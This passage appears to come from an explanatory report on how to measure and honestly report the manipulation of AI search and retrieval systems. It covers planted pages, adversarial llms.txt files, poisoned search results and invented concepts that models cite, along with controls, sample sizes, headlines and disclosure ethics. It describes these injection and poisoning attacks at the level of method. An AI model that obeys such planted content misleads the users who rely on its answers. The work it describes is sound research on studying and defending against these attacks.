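Qian and colleagues choose two main comparisons in advance, both with the safeguards on. The first compares the security loss with an adversarial file and with no file. The second compares usefulness with a benign file and with no file, because a system that rejects everything would look safe but fail its users. Comparisons between adversarial and benign files, and between the safeguards and plain reading, are secondary.

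The "ignore" setting checks the experiment itself. If the system never reads the file, its content can't affect the results, so any consistent difference in results between the three versions means something else has changed.

The denominator of every rate includes all assigned trials, and failed fetches, timeouts and blocked requests appear separately. In a small pilot by Qian and colleagues, the model adopted no known false targets in 24 answers without a file, but two answers were unresolved, so the rate was between 0% and 8.3%. With the adversarial file reduced to its approved links, one answer was unresolved, so the rate was between 0% and 4.2%. The second rate could therefore be anywhere from 8.3 percentage points lower than the first to 4.2 points higher.

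The pilot also happened to measure chance variation. After the researchers removed the prose, the model received identical input from the benign and adversarial files, yet the automatic scoring accepted 22 of 24 answers in one condition and 23 of 24 in the other. A gap of one answer at this sample size is therefore not evidence of a difference between conditions.

Qian and colleagues have not run the full protocol or set its sample size and pass marks. For a web page, the three conditions would be no page, a neutral twin without the manipulation, and the manipulated page. Comparing the manipulated page with its twin isolates the effect of the manipulation, while comparing the twin with no page shows what honest publishing would have achieved. Outsiders can test these conditions on a commercial product, but only the company can switch the product's safeguards on and off.

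### Matching the wording to the evidence

The evidence a report needs depends on its wording. The table gives a reasonable minimum for four common claims.

| Wording | Control | Repeats | Independent topics | Interface and version | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A model given this page does X" | Neutral twin in the same context | 20 fresh answers per version | One, if the claim names it | Model version, settings and full prompt | All answers, including unresolved ones |
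| "A pipeline of this kind does X" | Twin that must also pass retrieval | Several runs of each query | 100 queries from a stated set, on at least three pipelines | Every component, and the document collection | All query-page pairs, including pages never retrieved |
| "Product P did X on this date when shown the page" | Twin at its own address, tested in alternation | 20 fresh sessions per version | One, if the claim names it | Website, app or developer interface; displayed model, date, country and language | All requests, including refusals and failed page loads |
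| "Product P finds and repeats such pages for this class of query" | Answers before publication, and neutral pages on randomly chosen topics | Daily questions for two weeks | 30 from the stated class, including contested ones | The ordinary consumer product, without forcing a search; any change of version | All answers since publication, including those without a search |

The numbers are rules of thumb based on sampling error and indexing delays. If the twin never produces the effect in its 20 answers, the other version needs at least five successes in 20 for the probability of a difference that large arising by chance to fall below 5%. With a hundred independent queries, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about ten percentage points either way. Thirty topics are a low minimum for the last claim, because a measured rate of 50% would still be compatible with a true rate anywhere from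 33% to 67%. Two weeks allows for slow indexing, since ChatGPT's citations took three to five days to build up in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

Most published studies support narrower claims than their readers might make. Yin and colleagues tested 200 queries with each of two retrievers, but one small model did both the reranking and generation. Their rates therefore describe that pipeline, and a claim about "pipelines of this kind" would need further tests. Liu and colleagues come closest to the last row because they used the consumer products and kept the full denominator. However, their live tests of citation rates covered only 13 subjects, 12 of them invented, and they published no neutral articles for comparison.

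The minimum can also be too strict. If a product sends a planted secret from a test account to an attacker's server, one verified transfer proves the leak, because the same secret wouldn't appear there by chance. Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their own checklist are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that following it blindly is likely to do harm.

### One result and its headlines

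In an invented example, researchers give an open model ten product pages, including one they have manipulated to promote a $199 coffee machine. They ask five shopping questions ten times each. The machine comes first in 40 of the 50 answers, compared with 10 of 50 when a neutral version of the page replaces the manipulated one.

An overstated headline would be "Hackers can hijack ChatGPT's shopping advice 80% of the time". An accurate sentence would be:

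Researchers placed a manipulated page among ten product pages and gave them directly to one open model. Across five questions, the model ranked the promoted machine first in 40 of 50 answers, compared with 10 of 50 when the page was neutral. The researchers did not test whether a search product would find the page.

The headline names a product that nobody tested, and "80% of the time" presents a share of trials as a share of ordinary use. If a product put the page into the context for 5% of relevant queries, and its model responded in the same way, 4% of answers to those queries would have the page in the context and rank the machine first. The manipulation added 60 percentage points, so the 80% includes successes that would have happened without it. The experiment's rate has a 95% interval of 67% to 89% if the answers are independent, and a wider one if answers to the same question resemble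 each other.

An accurate headline can be short. "Planted page swayed an AI model in lab test" is shorter than the overstated version and would be true.

Southern (2026) covered the study by Liu and colleagues for Search Engine Journal under an accurate headline, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. "Cited" is the right verb because Perplexity cited the planted pages without repeating any of their markers. "Made-up concept" makes clear that the subject was invented, and the article's summary adds that other topics "mostly didn't land". The summary correctly mentions four English-web tools, although eight of the ten products cited the concept once the Chinese ones are included. A reader could still miss how much easier an invented subject is to manipulate than a contested one.

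Liu and colleagues write in the paper's introduction that markers appeared in up to 65.7% of subsequent responses. They identify this as the strongest result, which came from Doubao on the invented concept after it had first cited a planted page. Across all products, subjects and days of the main test, markers appeared in 7.5% of responses (75 of 1,004), so a headline that applied the larger figure to the whole experiment would be almost nine times too high.

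The claim in the 404 Media headline "It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search, Research Suggests" belongs in the table's last row. The experiment behind it altered search results for three open research systems in a simulation, so it supports a version of the claim in the second row. "Thirteen planted words swayed AI research agents in a simulation" would have been accurate and still worth reading.

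A single case can be accurate without showing how often manipulation succeeds. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) introduces a radio interview on the subject with the example of an invented deodorant that ChatGPT recommended ahead of real ones. The example shows that such manipulation can work, but it doesn't establish how easy it is, which depends on how many attempts failed and how many real deodorants had pages competing for the same query.

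### The dispute over the bar

People who favour early reports can point to long practice in security, where one working demonstration has usually been enough. The CVE rules require only reasonable evidence. There is a further argument for early reports in AI search, because the company can look up whether a page entered the model's context and an outsider often can't. If outsiders had to estimate exposure before reporting, the companies that disclose the least would receive the fewest reports.

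Waiting for better evidence also gives manipulators more time. Liu and colleagues found 13 firms advertising services to raise a client's visibility in AI answers, with prices in the English-language market starting at $29 a month. Publicity may lead companies to act. NDTV reports that chatbots' answers about bixonimania, an invented eye disease, began to change after its inventor posted about the experiment, although articles exposing the hoax could have changed the answers without any repair by the companies. Early publication also lets critics find mistakes. Ahrefs published its fake-brand experiment on 10 December 2025, and by 28 December Search Engine Journal had published a critique of its conclusions, according to PPC Land.

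One argument for requiring more evidence before someone reports a problem in AI search is that it may be harder to reproduce than an ordinary software bug. A bug in unchanged code usually recurs when somebody repeats the same steps, so one demonstration helps the company find it. A planted claim in one AI answer may depend on chance, that day's search results or a stored copy, so the company may find nothing to repair.

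False alarms can also outnumber real findings, a problem that Arp and colleagues discuss for security detectors. Suppose researchers test 1,000 suspected effects, of which 50 are real. A quick test that detects 90% of the real effects and wrongly confirms 10% of the others would produce 45 correct reports and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the company's investigations would be wasted. If researchers reported only effects that also passed a second, independent test with the same error rates, they would send about 41 correct reports and 10 false ones. The second test would miss four or five real weaknesses, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those weaknesses could do.

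Rates need more care than demonstrations because people use them to make choices. A hospital might buy the product with the lower published attack success rate, even though one study counted only first-place rankings as successes and the other counted any mention. A regulator could write a rule with a threshold that fits only one test design. A company can seldom refute an unfair rate without publishing data it would rather keep private.

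Much of this disagreement disappears once people separate claims that a product did something from claims about how often it does it. A demonstration with a control supports the first kind of claim. The arguments for speed mostly concern such findings, while the arguments for caution mostly concern percentages. Researchers could therefore compromise by telling the company privately even when the evidence is weak, but publishing a product's success rate only when the evidence is strong.

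Private disclosure keeps the cost of a false alarm fairly low. A researcher can send the page, the question, the answer and the exact time, and the company can check its records. But the compromise has several weaknesses:

- The company may decline the report because changed answers fall outside its bounty rules, or may simply not respond. Liu and colleagues told all ten companies' products about their findings. Six acknowledged receipt and said they would consider the findings in future work, which is neither confirmation nor a repair.
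- A company could block the reported page and leave the weakness in place. A retest therefore needs a new page on a new subject.
- Users learn nothing while the report stays private, even if they could protect themselves by checking a source.
- If "strong evidence" means evidence from internal logs, a company could prevent publication by refusing access.

The compromise works better with a deadline, after which researchers could publish the demonstration as an existence claim, with its date and control but no rate for the product. They should be free to publish counts from their own trials at any time. "Forty of 50 trials" simply describes an experiment; the problem is applying that 80% to a product's ordinary users. The evidence required to report a rate for the product should be limited to what outsiders can obtain, as in the table, so that a company can't avoid measurement through secrecy.

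A flaw that can leak private data calls for a shorter deadline than one that changes the ranking of coffee machines. In either case, publishing a percentage is less urgent, because the company can start a repair without one.

Replication can also conflict with preventing misuse. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release their full code, and mention a project in which rebuilding other people's defences took five times as long as testing them. Liu and colleagues refuse to release their templates for generating articles, because marketers and propagandists could reuse them, but may share aggregate data instead. Giving the templates privately to a few independent teams would allow a proper replication with less risk than publishing them, though somebody would have to choose the teams.

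### Ethics and access

A live-web test is the strongest test of a product, but it is also the most likely to harm bystanders because it puts false material where anyone can find it. Cornell researchers considered this "ethically unacceptable", 404 Media reports, so they altered search results privately in their Reddit simulation. As a result, they did not test the effect of false material on the live web.

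Liu and colleagues accepted some pollution and tried to limit it. They avoided health, finance, politics and public safety, and did not impersonate anyone. They deleted the posts under their own accounts within four weeks of each phase, labelled any they could still edit, and then queried all ten products again to check for traces. The 13 posts from the $14 purchase belonged to the vendor's accounts, so they could only ask for their removal.

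Bixonimania shows that labeling a fake paper as fake may not be enough to stop its claims from spreading. Besides the disclaimer, the fake papers thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Researchers in India still cited them in the journal *Cureus*. Even if whoever plants a false claim deletes the original, they can't delete every text that repeats it.

Researchers can most safely test manipulation on harmless, made-up subjects, but these have little competition and so are the easiest to manipulate. Researchers shouldn't plant anything on the queries where manipulation could hurt people most, such as those about cancer treatment or loans. The lack of live results on such queries therefore doesn't show whether manipulation would work there.

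Terms of service can also make testing harder. Liu and colleagues kept their query rates low and describe their conduct as consistent with the platforms' terms "to the best of our understanding", but don't claim that anyone formally reviewed it. A low query rate means small samples or long studies, and the product may change during a long study.

Outsiders also lack query logs, so they can't know whether their questions resemble what people ask. Liu and colleagues wrote 120 questions, 30 in each of four categories, and don't claim that this mix matches real traffic. Google's 20 most-cited sites supplied 48.2% of its citations for product questions but 25.7% for news, so the chance of a post on one of those sites being cited probably depends on the kind of query. If researchers knew the true share of each kind, they could reweight their results to match.

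Qian and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, want one identifier to connect every step of a trial, from retrieval to action. They point out that logs of final answers alone omit which pages the system discovered, how the ranking shifted and which actions it blocked. With records of every step, a company could tell whether an attack failed because the page was missing, the reranker dropped it or the model didn't use it. It could also count the users who received a changed answer, which no outside experiment can do.

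Qian and colleagues also suggest a "shadow mode" for llms.txt, in which the system records whether reading the file would have changed the results but still gives users the ordinary answer. A company could test manipulated pages in the same way. It could add them to a private copy of its index and run real queries against that copy, without publishing anything or misleading anyone. It could even study medical and financial queries safely this way.

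Logs of real queries contain private information, so companies have good reason not to publish them. An independent auditor could work inside the company and release only aggregate figures, such as the share of queries that trigger a search and the share in which a test page reached the model's context. The auditor would need to choose the test pages and the sample of queries, because a company that chose both could arrange a reassuring result. The auditor would equally need the right to publish an unfavourable rate.

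In the meantime, companies could take a much smaller step and tell registered researchers how often the researchers' own test pages entered the model's context and how often an answer cited them. Sharing these counts would reveal little about users or rival publishers, and it would supply the exposure figure that outside tests most often lack.
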